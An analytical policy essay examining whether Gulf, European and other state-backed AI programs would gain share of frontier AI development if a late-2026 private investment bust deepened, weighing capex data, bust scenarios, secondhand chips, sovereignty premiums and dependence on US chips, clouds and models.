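# Whether State-Backed AI Programs in the Gulf, Europe and Elsewhere Would Gain from a Private Investment Bust

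## What state-backed AI programs are and how a private bust could raise their share

A state-backed AI program builds AI models or computing capacity that a government owns, funds or sponsors as national policy. Politicians and companies also call this sovereign AI. Such programs exist in the Gulf monarchies, Europe and several Asian countries. Nearly all are small compared with the private, mostly American companies that fund the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the computing capacity needed to train them.

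In the fall of 2026, investors sold shares in many of those companies and their suppliers, and lenders became more selective. If private investment stopped altogether, governments that kept funding AI could end up with a larger share of frontier development. But their own programs could also turn out to have depended on that private money.

Governments have reasons to fund AI that do not depend on profit. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, written for the British policy institute Chatham House, Bego (2026) traces the push for sovereign AI to a fear that relying on other countries for a pivotal technology leaves a state exposed as the world grows more hostile. Governments with that fear may accept higher costs or less mature products in return for independence. Budgets based on these motives need not fall when the stock market does, which is the simplest reason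 to think a private bust could raise the state share.

### Four forms of state backing

The closest tie is outright ownership. Humain, which Saudi Arabia launched in May 2025 as its national AI company, is a subsidiary of the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign (state-owned) wealth fund.

Other developers are companies in which a state holds shares alongside private investors. G42, an Abu Dhabi company founded in 2018 by a brother of the emirate's ruler, develops models and data centers. Its shareholders include the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. Mistral, a Paris company that develops language models, has mostly private investors, but the French public investment bank, Bpifrance, is also an investor.

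A government can also pay for a public computing center and leave its users to develop the models. The European Union's planned AI gigafactories follow this approach, though they would also use private money. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. Finally, a government can fund a public research institute that develops models itself. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi government body, makes the Falcon models, which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

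A bust would affect these programs differently. Humain needs the approval of one owner, and TII runs on a government budget. G42 and Mistral can lose their private co-investors, and a gigafactory needs public and private partners to invest jointly.

State money does not always end up in a state program. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, reports that AI came to cost more than G42 could fund, so G42 and Mubadala set up MGX, an investment company with a target of $100 billion in AI holdings. MGX co-founded Stargate, the American data center venture of OpenAI and Oracle, and was part of the group that bought Aligned Data Centers, one of the largest American operators, at a valuation of $40 billion. The computing capacity that MGX helps to pay for in the United States mainly serves American companies, so it should count as private in any comparison,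 even though a state fund owns part of it. If alarm in Abu Dhabi led MGX to invest less, spending counted as private would therefore fall too.

### How much private companies spend

The best single measure of private spending is the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. These four are hyperscalers, companies that run computing centers on the largest scale. Early in 2026, by Alexander's count, they planned to spend about $650 billion that year, more than four times what they had spent in 2023. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own forecasts each quarter. By late October the total was $720–740 billion, so projections of $650–700 billion are now out of date.

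That is a forecast. By the end of September the four companies had spent a little over $515 billion, more than $210 billion of it in the third quarter, which was 84% more than in the same quarter a year earlier. To meet the forecast they would have to spend another $205–225 billion by the end of the year. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, for example, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business and much of the rest to things like warehouses. Even after a generous deduction for spending unrelated to AI, the four companies spend more in a quarter than MGX hopes to invest in total.

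The gap in compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, is just as wide. Analysts often measure compute in gigawatts because chips and their cooling use so much electricity. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group cited by Alexander, estimates that the United States had around 15 gigawatts of AI compute at the start of 2026, about three quarters of the world's total. The six Gulf states together had about 1 gigawatt of data center capacity at the end of 2024, counting sites still under construction, and most of that was for ordinary cloud services. Much larger Gulf projects have followed, but they are mostly plans. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, were due during 2026.

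### The sell-off of fall 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, set a record on October 6, 2026. On November 5 it was heading for a loss of more than 10% from that peak. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), attributed that day's selling to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which investors feared would stall data center construction. Analysts at UBS thought pauses in building could put at risk about 30% of the American data center capacity expected in 2028. Investors already doubted the returns on AI spending, and interest rates had been rising since late summer. Rising rates hurt neoclouds most, because these smaller companies borrow heavily to buy the AI chips they rent out. Two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their market value in a month.

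Chip makers fell nearly as hard. The PHLX Semiconductor Index dropped more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that it had done so two months in a row (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). On December 4 it lost another 6.4% and closed at 9,362, about 36% below its June 22 record (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). News broke that day that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been flat for two months at about $50 billion, almost 20% below the company's target. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, delayed its quarterly filing.

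The chip index had climbed steeply before this. It ended 2025 at 7,083, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026), so even after the fall of December 4 it was 32% higher than at the start of the year.

A private bust is a large and lasting fall in private investment in AI, in the chips that companies order and the sites they build. A fall in a company's share price doesn't directly reduce its cash, because investors trade shares with each other. It hurts the company later, when it wants to issue new shares or when lenders take the price as a warning. Orders also continue for years after investors become less optimistic. At the end of September, Google alone had committed to $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun.

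New money was still coming in while prices fell. On November 20, when the chip index lost 10.7%, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed its initial public offering and a concurrent private placement, which together raised about $119.5 billion. CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) that the offering was the largest stock market debut ever, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI, had raised in June. The combined total should be discounted slightly, because about $26 billion came from seven companies that sell chips, memory or cloud capacity, including Nvidia and Google, and part of that may return to them as Anthropic's orders. The public offering raised the remaining $93.5 billion, in a terrible month for technology shares.

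The hyperscalers' spending plans are weaker evidence than they look because the companies gave them in October, before the worst of the selling. All four told investors to expect higher spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Their next results, normally due in late January, will be the first real test of whether falling share prices have led them to cancel orders.

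### Three kinds of bust

How much a bust would help or harm a state program depends a good deal on what exactly breaks.

In a **mild repricing**, investors pay less for AI companies, lenders charge more, and the weakest firms merge or close. Total spending grows more slowly or dips for a while. This is a borderline case of a bust because the fall in investment may be neither large nor lasting, but it best describes the market of early December 2026.

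In a **closing of capital markets**, AI companies can no longer sell new shares or bonds on terms they can afford, even though their customers keep paying. Signs of this appeared in the fall. Mills (2026) reported in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* that debt now funds about a third of AI capital spending, and that worldwide issues of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. JPMorgan's chief executive confirmed that the bank was tightening credit. About $18 billion in loans for an Oracle data center campus became distressed, and Firmus, an Nvidia-backed cloud company, shelved its stock market debut.

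Morgan Stanley's analysts instead saw September as a pause, 高 reports in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*. They thought borrowers had raised so much in the first half that they could wait, while permits and a jump in interest rates held up individual projects. By the end of September, the year's total issuance had reached $466 billion, against $216 billion in all of 2025. The bank expected the large companies to return to the bond market before New Year, and Meta opened its first euro bond sale on November 4, according to Business Standard's *Meta kicks off first euro bond sale* (2026). The bond market seems to have stayed open to companies with strong balance sheets, but it was nearly closed to neoclouds such as CoreWeave, whose debt yielded more than 15% in October.

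If capital markets shut for everyone, companies that depend on outside money would have to stop building almost at once, but the four hyperscalers would not. Over the twelve months to September, they had $62 billion left after capital spending, by Fitzgerald's figures, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter alone, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in. The four could therefore keep spending at roughly the past year's level from their own income, but would have to give up most of the increase they plan for 2027.

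**A collapse in demand for AI services** could come if customers decide that AI is not worth its price, or that much cheaper models will do. Revenue would fall, chips would stand idle, and even a company with plenty of cash would have no reason to buy more. The research firm Gartner, in a forecast that Mills cites, expects AI providers to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and to earn no more than $3.6 trillion from it by then. A gap of that size could end in a collapse, but there was little sign of one in the fall of 2026. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, and Google's cloud sales rose 103% from a year earlier, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*. OpenAI's flat revenue looks more like trouble at one seller than a general fall in demand. On the day that news drove down chip makers'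 shares, Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record, according to the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 in *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026).

A collapse in demand would also be the hardest on state programs, at least those that hope to sell computing time or models abroad. A ministry that wants a model for its own use could still continue its work.

### What a bust does to the state share

"Frontier share" can mean a developer's or country's share of frontier investment, of compute, or of the leading models. A bust changes shares of investment first and shares of compute much more slowly. It may not change shares of the leading models at all, because a frontier model requires a very large number of chips under one developer's control, and ten countries that each have half a percent of the world's compute may not produce even one such model.

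Bego expects that a market correction could shift attention from costly frontier models to cheaper, open models that are good enough for most uses, and that smaller countries would compete better there. This may well happen, but it would raise those countries' share of the AI market without changing their share of the frontier.

As an invented example, suppose private developers hold 100 units of compute and add 60 a year, while state programs hold 5 and add 3. The state share is then 4.8% of both the new compute and the total, and it stays there as long as both sides keep adding at that pace. The table shows the position after one year in which something changes.

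| Illustrative case | Private units added | State units added | State share of new compute | State share of all compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bust | 60 | 3 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Private additions halve | 30 | 3 | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| Both halve | 30 | 1.5 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Private additions fall by two thirds, state additions by one third | 20 | 2 | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| Private additions stop | 0 | 3 | 100% | 7.4% |

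When private additions halve, the state share of new compute nearly doubles, from 3 in 63 (4.8%) to 3 in 33 (9.1%), even though the state programs buy no more chips than before. Their share can rise even if they shrink. If private additions fall to 20 and state additions to 2, the state share is again 9.1%, although governments are buying a third less. Anyone who reports a rising state share after a bust should therefore also report whether the programs grew.

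The share of all compute moves so little because a bust cuts new purchases but leaves installed chips in place, so private developers keep their first 100 units. After a year of private buying at half speed, state programs hold 8 units out of 138, or 5.8%. Even if private buying stopped completely, their share would rise only to 7.4%. The gains disappear entirely if governments cut in the same proportion as everyone else.

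A longer bust raises the state share of all compute further. If private additions run at half their old rate for three years, the share reaches 6.9% and keeps rising toward 9.1% without reaching it. Aging hardware speeds this up somewhat. Google estimates that its servers have a useful life of about six years, so in a long slump the private stock would begin to wear out unless its owners replaced it.

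State programs could also raise their share quickly by buying installed chips from private owners. If they kept up their usual purchases in the year that private additions halved, and also bought 5 used units from a bankrupt private firm, they would finish that year with 13 of 138 units, or 9.4%. That is more than they could ever reach through their usual purchases alone if private developers kept buying at half their earlier rate.

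## The case that state-backed programs would gain

The argument that state-backed programs would gain from a private bust has four premises. Governments can keep spending when investors stop. A bust lowers the price of chips, data centers and skilled staff. Governments can guarantee sales for their national suppliers by buying from them. And private developers, short of money, cut back on training new models.

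People conclude from this that state-backed programs would win more customers and that they would build the most capable models, often without distinguishing the two claims. Steady money, cheaper inputs and guaranteed buyers might be enough to win customers, but to build the most capable models, these programs would also need their private rivals to slow down a great deal.

### State money when investors leave

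Economists call spending counter-cyclical when it holds steady or rises while the private economy shrinks. State spending on AI could be counter-cyclical because governments fear depending on foreign suppliers, and a stock market crash doesn't remove that fear.

European governments gained concrete reasons for the fear in 2025, several of which Bego lists in the Chatham House paper. In February the Trump administration threatened to cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to push Kyiv into a minerals deal. In July the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services after American sanctions. By March 2026, 86% of Europeans in one poll thought it plausible that Washington would suddenly restrict Europe's access to critical technology.

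Some money has followed. The Dutch defense ministry is building its own cloud, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, giving European autonomy as a reason. EU countries spent about €381 billion on defense in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier, and a growing share goes to new technology. But a tenth of that total, if it went to AI, would be little more than half of what Amazon alone spent in the third quarter of 2026. China is the one country where the state already supplies most AI investment. According to an estimate Bego cites, its government provided $56 billion of the $98 billion invested in Chinese AI in 2025.

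The security motive applies to countries that lead in AI too. Bego expects American AI companies to present themselves as too strategically important to fail, and thinks Washington might take over some of their infrastructure spending if the market no longer pays for it. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI policy work at Vanderbilt University, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that a bailout could be disguised as tax breaks or overpriced government contracts. By his count, 30 to 40 American states already give data centers tax breaks. If the United States supports its private developers for the same reasons that France or Abu Dhabi supports its own, the bust would shift less frontier AI development to other countries.

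A motive also isn't a budget. A government can want independence as much as ever and still lack the money after a crash.

### Cheaper chips, data centers and staff

A country that built little during the boom has few stranded assets (those that no longer earn what they cost) and can buy what others overbuilt. Bego calls this a second-mover advantage and cites the dot-com crash of the early 2000s as the precedent. *What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) makes a similar comparison with the fiber-optic cables of the late 1990s, in which investors could lose enormous sums while utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply. Sovereign wealth funds already buy infrastructure, so they would be natural bidders.

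The best objection comes from Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University. He writes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that AI chips have useful lives of one to three years. By contrast, railroad tracks laid in the 1880s were still viable in the 1920s, and much of the fiber laid in the 1990s is still in use. In a 2027 bust, a data center full of two-year-old Nvidia H100 chips would be almost worthless. Bego concedes in a footnote that chips lose value quickly.

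I̶n̶ practice old chips have held up better than this.

Computing time had not become cheap by late November 2026, even though chip makers' shares had collapsed. The rental price of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, was still rising in the week to November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The newer B200 rose 4.7% that week to $9.52 an hour, while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85.

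In a real bust those prices would presumably fall, but the chips would still be useful. An H100 can do the same calculations as when it was new, though it uses more electricity for each than a newer chip would. A government could do very well with such chips if it wants to run models for its hospitals or tax offices, but a developer using them to try to train the world's best model would be competing against companies with newer hardware, which is the situation Kshirsagar has in mind. Secondhand chips would therefore help state programs win customers much more than they would help them build frontier models.

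Buildings and grid connections last longer than chips. Ramzanali suggests that the US government could buy data centers cheaply from insolvent neoclouds and turn them into a public cloud, since the Department of Energy's laboratories already know how to run such sites. Most of the overbuilding is in the United States, however, and other governments can't move data centers home, though they could move chips if Washington allowed it. Bertoldi and Buti (2026), in *The AI Boom Is America's Bubble and Europe's Problem*, expect the infrastructure to go on supporting the American economy after a crash, while countries without it share the losses. A foreign fund could buy an American site, but that would make it a landlord to American AI companies.

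States could also buy failed AI developers or hire the people they lay off. Bego lists the shortage of skilled engineers among the main barriers for smaller competitors, and reports that in 2026, for the first time, more tech workers were moving from the United States to Europe than the reverse. Buying a leading American lab would be much harder than hiring from it, because the US government might want the lab too. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have proposed that the United States consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if markets judge them unviable, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). Ramzanali wants a public program to employ laid-off American tech workers, so foreign governments might also have to compete for staff.

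### Guaranteed customers and the sovereignty premium

A government can also support a developer by buying its products. A long public contract brings in revenue when private customers hesitate, and lenders may accept it as security. According to a summary by AI Directory, the columnist Martin Sandbu has urged the EU to use public purchasing to support European technology rather than chase the United States and China. Bego thinks governments could go further and penalize private companies for depending on foreign suppliers, much as carbon taxes penalize emissions.

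All this assumes that buyers will accept a sovereignty premium, meaning higher prices or lower quality, to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. Bego's main example is OneWeb, a low-Earth-orbit satellite network owned by the French operator Eutelsat. OneWeb had struggled against Starlink, which is still much more mature. In 2025, as European governments began to worry that Washington could use Starlink against them, Eutelsat's share price surged and, according to Bego, its order book grew. Taiwan, which wants backup connections in case of an invasion, also turned to OneWeb. In October, Eutelsat (2025) announced an agreement with Greenland's national telecom provider.

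The company's figures support most of this account. In the year to June 2025, OneWeb's revenue rose 84% to €187 million, but its backlog of signed contracts stayed flat at about €1 billion, according to de Selding's *Eutelsat*. New orders therefore only kept pace with deliveries. Revenue from low-orbit services grew another 69.5% the next year, to €297 million, according to Eutelsat's *Full Year 2025-26 Results* (2026). In the quarter to September 2026, growth slowed to about 30%, and revenue of €70.9 million was slightly below the previous year's quarterly average.

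Eutelsat's total backlog has since reached €12.1 billion, of which the company attributes €8.9 billion to building IRIS², the EU's planned secure satellite network. Via Satellite's *Eutelsat Grows LEO Revenue Grew by 80% in Fiscal Year* (2025) reported that the French armed forces signed a framework agreement worth €1 billion and that the French and British governments both put in new capital. But Eutelsat's shares fell by as much as 8% on one day in August 2026 because profits looked weak, according to Lo Nostro's *Eutelsat sees revenue growth as OneWeb expands, shares drop on margin outlook*.

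Governments can keep a second supplier in business and growing if they act as both its customers and its shareholders, as they did for OneWeb. That case is good evidence for the power of public buying. But SpaceX had no trouble raising money at the time, so it offers little evidence of what happens when the market leader runs out of money.

A bust could raise or lower the sovereignty premium. Suppose a national supplier charges €120 for a service that an American company sells for €100, below cost, with investors covering the loss. The premium is €20. If the investors leave and the American company has to charge €115, the premium shrinks to €5. But if demand collapses and American companies with idle chips cut their price to €70, the premium rises to €50. National suppliers would therefore be better off if the bust closed capital markets than if it caused demand to collapse.

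### Three races

Bego starts the argument about a market correction by dividing the AI race into three: the race to develop the most advanced AI (the frontier), the race to spread AI through the economy (diffusion), and the race to find uses for it (application). American companies have spent as if the frontier were the race that matters, and Bego thinks no other country can credibly match them. In 2025 they attracted 75% of the world's venture capital for AI, against 6% for the EU and 5% each for Britain and China.

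Investors fund the frontier race because they expect the winners to earn the money back. Deutsche Bank estimated in 2025 that the major AI companies would have to close a shortfall of around $800 billion by 2028 to recoup what they had already invested. If investors stopped believing in those returns, Bego argues, attention could shift to spreading and applying AI, which often costs far less. China already emphasizes lean and often open models, as do India and, to an extent, the EU. Bego adds that countries that spread a technology best have quite often beaten those that invented it.

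The precedent is DeepSeek's R1, an open Chinese model released in January 2025. It performed nearly as well as the best American models, apparently at a much lower cost, and briefly caused a stock market panic. Bego thinks a full bust could make that shift permanent.

Cheap infrastructure and available engineers would then help more countries to compete. A bust in America could also increase demand for sovereign AI in Europe and Asia for political reasons. AI companies that lose commercial customers would look for military and government contracts, and Bego expects this to make foreign buyers trust them less and want suppliers of their own.

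Bego calls these conclusions speculative and allows for the opposite outcome, in which the surviving giants hoard the cheap infrastructure, patents and staff. The main winners named in the paper are Chinese developers of open models, not Gulf or European ones. That matters because a country can spread the use of AI widely without having its own model. If French hospitals ran a free Chinese model in a public computing center, for example, the center would gain users that Mistral would lose.

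### Whether second best is good enough

Several European writers think the opening lies in applications. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, argued in the Financial Times' *Europe must be ready when the AI bubble bursts* (2025) that a German carmaker needs a system trained on good engineering data, not a chatbot trained on the whole internet. Schaake expects that after a bust, customers will ask whether they need the most expensive models at all. Hullin and Schwab (2026), in *Why Europe could benefit from the end of the AI hype*, warn that Europe's greatest risk is to copy the bubble late. INSEAD Knowledge's *Europe's Historic Second Chance* gives the most ambitious forecast, putting Europe's potential share of the next-generation AI market at over 25%. That forecast concerns AI for the physical world and depends on Europe getting much better at turning research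 into large companies, not on a bust.

Customers may already be economizing. Paid use of large AI models rose 79% from October to November 2026, but the average price fell 39%, so spending grew only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). This is weak evidence that buyers are switching to cheaper, "good enough" models, because the average price also falls when sellers charge less for the same models.

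The comparison with satellites works for some uses of AI. Once a satellite link carries a government's calls and data reliably, a faster rival doesn't make it any worse. Similarly, once a model can accurately transcribe a medical appointment or sort tax forms, a better model adds little.

Relying on older or weaker models works badly where the user has an opponent. A bank that defends its network with last year's model is worse off if attackers have this year's. Weaker models may also be unable, at any price, to do tasks that only the newest can, such as difficult research or long programming projects. Bego concedes that buyers who choose less mature products may miss some of AI's economic benefits, at least in the short term.

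*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario about the continent's dependence on AI, takes a much darker view. Frederike Kaltheuner's *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* summarizes its theory that the most advanced models create unprecedented economic value, that Europe's own are too far behind to rely on, and that there is no cheap shortcut to the frontier. Kaltheuner is critical of the scenario, and its premises are debatable, but one of its predictions came true faster than its authors expected when the US government decided to restrict access to an Anthropic model. In Tech Policy Press' *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong*, one of them discusses the decision and expects more such restrictions as models grow stronger.

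If restrictions like these can cut Europe off from the best models overnight, it has more reason to pay for its own, but it also loses more if its own are worse. A bust would ease this problem if it slowed progress at the frontier, because a model that is good enough today would stay good enough for longer.

### Whether they could reach the frontier

Few writers argue that a bust would let state-backed programs build the most capable models. Giles Merritt, the founder of the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe, comes closest. His article *How Europe's AI tortoise might overtake the US hare* imagines a crash that leaves Silicon Valley and Wall Street "licking their wounds for years" while Europe catches up and possibly overtakes. But Merritt says Europe would have to spend far more, and despite its title, the article is mostly about diffusion, particularly productivity and the low share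 of European businesses that use AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* calls for a European institution with enough compute to train frontier models, but as a policy for normal times, not as something a bust would make possible.

A better argument starts from some leading developers' dependence on investors. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for nine months, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). A net loss can include accounting charges that use no cash, so we can't tell from this figure how long the money from its stock market debut would last. Still, frontier models are expensive to train and, as Schneier and Sanders point out, newer ones can replace them within months. A developer that can't raise money might have to skip a training run, and a state program with a steady budget could then gain on it.

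How quickly a state program would catch up depends on its own pace and the leaders' pace. Suppose it is two years behind. If it advances at the leaders' old pace, it catches up in two years if they stop completely, or four if they slow to half that pace. If the program also advances at only half that pace, it never catches up unless the leaders slow down further. Matching the leaders' old pace would be very hard for programs that buy so few chips.

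Not all the leaders would have to stop, either. The four hyperscalers could keep buying chips with their own income, as Kshirsagar also expects, and two of them, Google and Meta, train their own leading models. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash could even strengthen such companies by letting them absorb weaker rivals. Cheaper, DeepSeek-style training methods wouldn't remove their advantage either. In *Europe 2031*, skeptics of the DeepSeek excitement note that American labs find large efficiency gains all the time, and a developer with more chips can get more out of each gain.

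State programs would have an opening at the frontier only if the hyperscalers also stopped training better models, most likely because customers no longer wanted to pay for them. A frontier model would then be hard to sell, so a state program would have to justify it on grounds of security or prestige alone.

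## The case that they would shrink too or stay dependent

Skeptics give two reasons to doubt that a private bust would help state-backed programs. One is that the programs would shrink too, because governments have tied their money to the same companies as private investors. The other is that the programs might grow but would still depend on foreign chips, cloud services and AI models. Evidence against one argument doesn't weaken the other, since a program can keep its whole budget and still need Washington's permission to buy chips.

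### The argument from shared exposure

Gulf states have lent to American technology companies and bought their shares for two decades (Phenomenal World, 2026). The Asia Group, a consultancy, therefore expects that lasting doubts about AI's returns would affect sovereign wealth portfolios too.

The exposure may have been growing in the fall of 2026. Sina's *阿联酋投资者将成OpenAI最大投资方，主权基金入场* (2026), a secondhand report, said in November that a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates would probably put more into OpenAI's next funding round than anyone else. Blakeley's *OpenAI's doom loop* (2026) reported that by early December OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from about $1.5 trillion in September.

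A fall in share prices doesn't reduce a fund's cash, so the harm to a national AI program depends on whether the fund has to sell shares to pay for it. Suppose a fund has $20 billion in cash, $30 billion in AI shares and $50 billion in assets it can't sell quickly, and has promised the program $20 billion a year. If the AI shares lose half their value, the fund's cash still covers the first year's payment. In the second year it has to sell shares. Two thirds of them would have covered the payment before the crash, but now all of them bring in only $15 billion. The program loses a quarter of that year's budget unless the government finds the rest elsewhere, such as from oil revenue or borrowing.

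Losses on paper therefore need not stop a state from spending, at least for a while. *Mubadala CEO* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, told an interviewer in November that AI was due for a mild reset and that its main bottleneck was compute, not capital. His comments don't suggest that the fund is short of money, though a chief executive has reasons to sound calm about a fund's holdings, and he was predicting a mild reset rather than a bust.

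Gulf governments may also invest in AI to secure American protection, the theme of QOSHE's *For the Gulf States, Investment in AI Is Partly About U.S. Protection* (2026). That motive would remain after a crash, but it could lead a fund to rescue a struggling American company with money it might have spent on a program at home.

A second premise is that state-backed data centers need private tenants. G42 is building Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an unsigned 2026 analysis. Emirati ministries and companies probably couldn't fill a gigawatt of capacity on their own soon. If OpenAI ran short of money and used less of that capacity, the UAE could lose money as both its investor and its landlord.

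However, a tenant's default may leave the state with a data center that is cheap to use. Suppose a tenant was going to pay $2.5 billion a year for a site that costs $500 million a year to run. While the tenant is there, a government that wants the chips for its own models has to give up the rent. If the tenant leaves and nobody else wants the space, the government can use the chips for only the $500 million running cost. It still has to repay whatever it borrowed to build the site, but it would owe that money even if the chips stood idle.

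This works only if the state owns the chips and may use them. If the tenant owns them, the state is left with only a building and a grid connection. The export license, which is the US government's permission to sell advanced AI chips to a given buyer abroad, may also restrict who can use them. In that case, the state would first need US approval.

The third premise is that the programs depend on private co-investors. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund set up a national AI company, Qai, alongside a $20 billion data center venture with the investment firm Brookfield. Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks for a data center near Paris, according to theCUBE Research. Suppose a government has $3 billion for a $9 billion project and expects investors to pay the rest. If they withdraw, the government has to triple its contribution or build a third as much. Even if prices fell by half, its $3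 billion would buy only what $6 billion used to, and the project would still be a third smaller than planned.

In some European projects, the outside investor is another state. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* puts the UAE's pledge to French data centers at $35.4–59 billion. Abu Dhabi's G42 is a partner in Colosseum, an Italian supercomputing project, and ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw* presents both projects as a boost to European digital sovereignty. If Abu Dhabi cut its foreign commitments to protect its program at home, Europe's capacity could shrink even if European governments kept paying.

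The last premise, that ministers would find AI spending harder to defend after a crash, has the least evidence. Brookings (2026) warns that sovereign AI can lead to "duplicative or stranded public investment", but it describes this as a general risk and does not forecast how voters would react to a bust. Still, it is easy to imagine tax revenue falling, hospitals needing money, and the opposition asking why the government is buying what investors have just abandoned.

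Gulf rulers would face less of this. *The Rise of the Gulf States as Artificial Intelligence Powers* (2026), from the Israeli security institute INSS, lists the absence of democratic constraints among the region's advantages in building data centers. European ministers could defend the spending as security policy, since they already describe much of it that way. GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that the EU's Technological Sovereignty Package, unveiled in June 2026, includes a proposal to ensure no supplier has a "kill switch" for sensitive public computing.

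The premises make it likely that some programs would shrink, especially those with private tenants and partners. An institute such as TII is much less exposed. But a program can shrink and still gain share, so skeptics would need to show that state programs would cut at least as deeply as their private rivals, which the argument so far does not establish.

### The argument from dependence

Even if the money lasts, the programs would grow mostly with foreign technology. *Programmable Sovereignty*, by the economists García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), describes what it calls the N-2 problem. If a country is sovereign over AI only when it can build and reproduce the whole technology itself, then only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China qualify. Every other country depends on one or both.

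*The Gulf sovereignty paradox* uses G42 as its main example. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company for a minority stake and a board seat. One condition was that G42 end its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology companies. The American and Emirati governments both received security assurances. G42 got advanced Nvidia chips and OpenAI's models only after accepting these terms, so the paper concludes that the UAE needed American permission to build infrastructure it calls sovereign.

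A program needs US permission each time it wants more American chips. In late 2025, the US Commerce Department licensed Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Phenomenal World. Recent Saudi approvals have come with security and reporting requirements. If Washington refused the next license, Saudi Arabia's Humain could have money, land and electricity but no new American chips.

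Abu Dhabi has partly chosen this position. When its first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips arrived in May 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said the country was "all in on American tech" and "not hedging" (The National, 2026). The UAE has hedged a little on AI models, since MGX has invested in Mistral and an Abu Dhabi university built a reasoning model, K2 Think, on Alibaba's Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model. But neither move gives the UAE another source of chips as good as Nvidia's.

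Cloud services create a different kind of dependence, because a foreign company can run a data center on home soil. Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities can use legal process to obtain data that American companies hold, including the questions users put to a model, wherever the servers are. A national oil company that uses AI for trading would reveal its production forecasts and hedging strategy in its questions, and a ministry would reveal which crises it is preparing for.

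The Iran war, which began in February 2026, exposed another danger of relying on American cloud companies. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that the Amazon cloud infrastructure behind Gulf banking and public services was also processing targeting data for American military operations. Iran then published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. Gulf governments had wanted control over their data but ended up sharing infrastructure with one side in a war, without a meaningful say in it.

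The models are often foreign too. Marc Owen Jones, a professor at Northwestern University in Qatar, told the Media Line in an article published by The Jerusalem Post that what is presented as sovereign AI in the Gulf is often a local interface on top of a Western model. On June 12, 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, which showed how risky this dependence can be. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, calls the cutoff the first use of the "kill switch" that Europeans had feared. CEPA, a policy institute, says that Washington lifted the ban after several weeks and that the ban had hurt the people who defend networks against attack.

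Governments can run open-weight models on their own computers, where nobody can switch them off remotely. Rohozinski points out in *Sovereignty by Download* that the top model in one ranking of open-weight systems in April 2026 was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A government using Kimi would still depend on Moonshot for the next version, and would have to retrain its systems to change to another model. A bust might also lead developers to stop giving their models away.

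Dependence would also be less of a problem if suppliers came to need state buyers more. In the earlier invented example, states accounted for about 5% of new purchases. If private purchases fell by two thirds and state purchases held steady, the states' share would rise to 13%. A chip maker would then have a strong reason to lobby Washington on behalf of its foreign customers.

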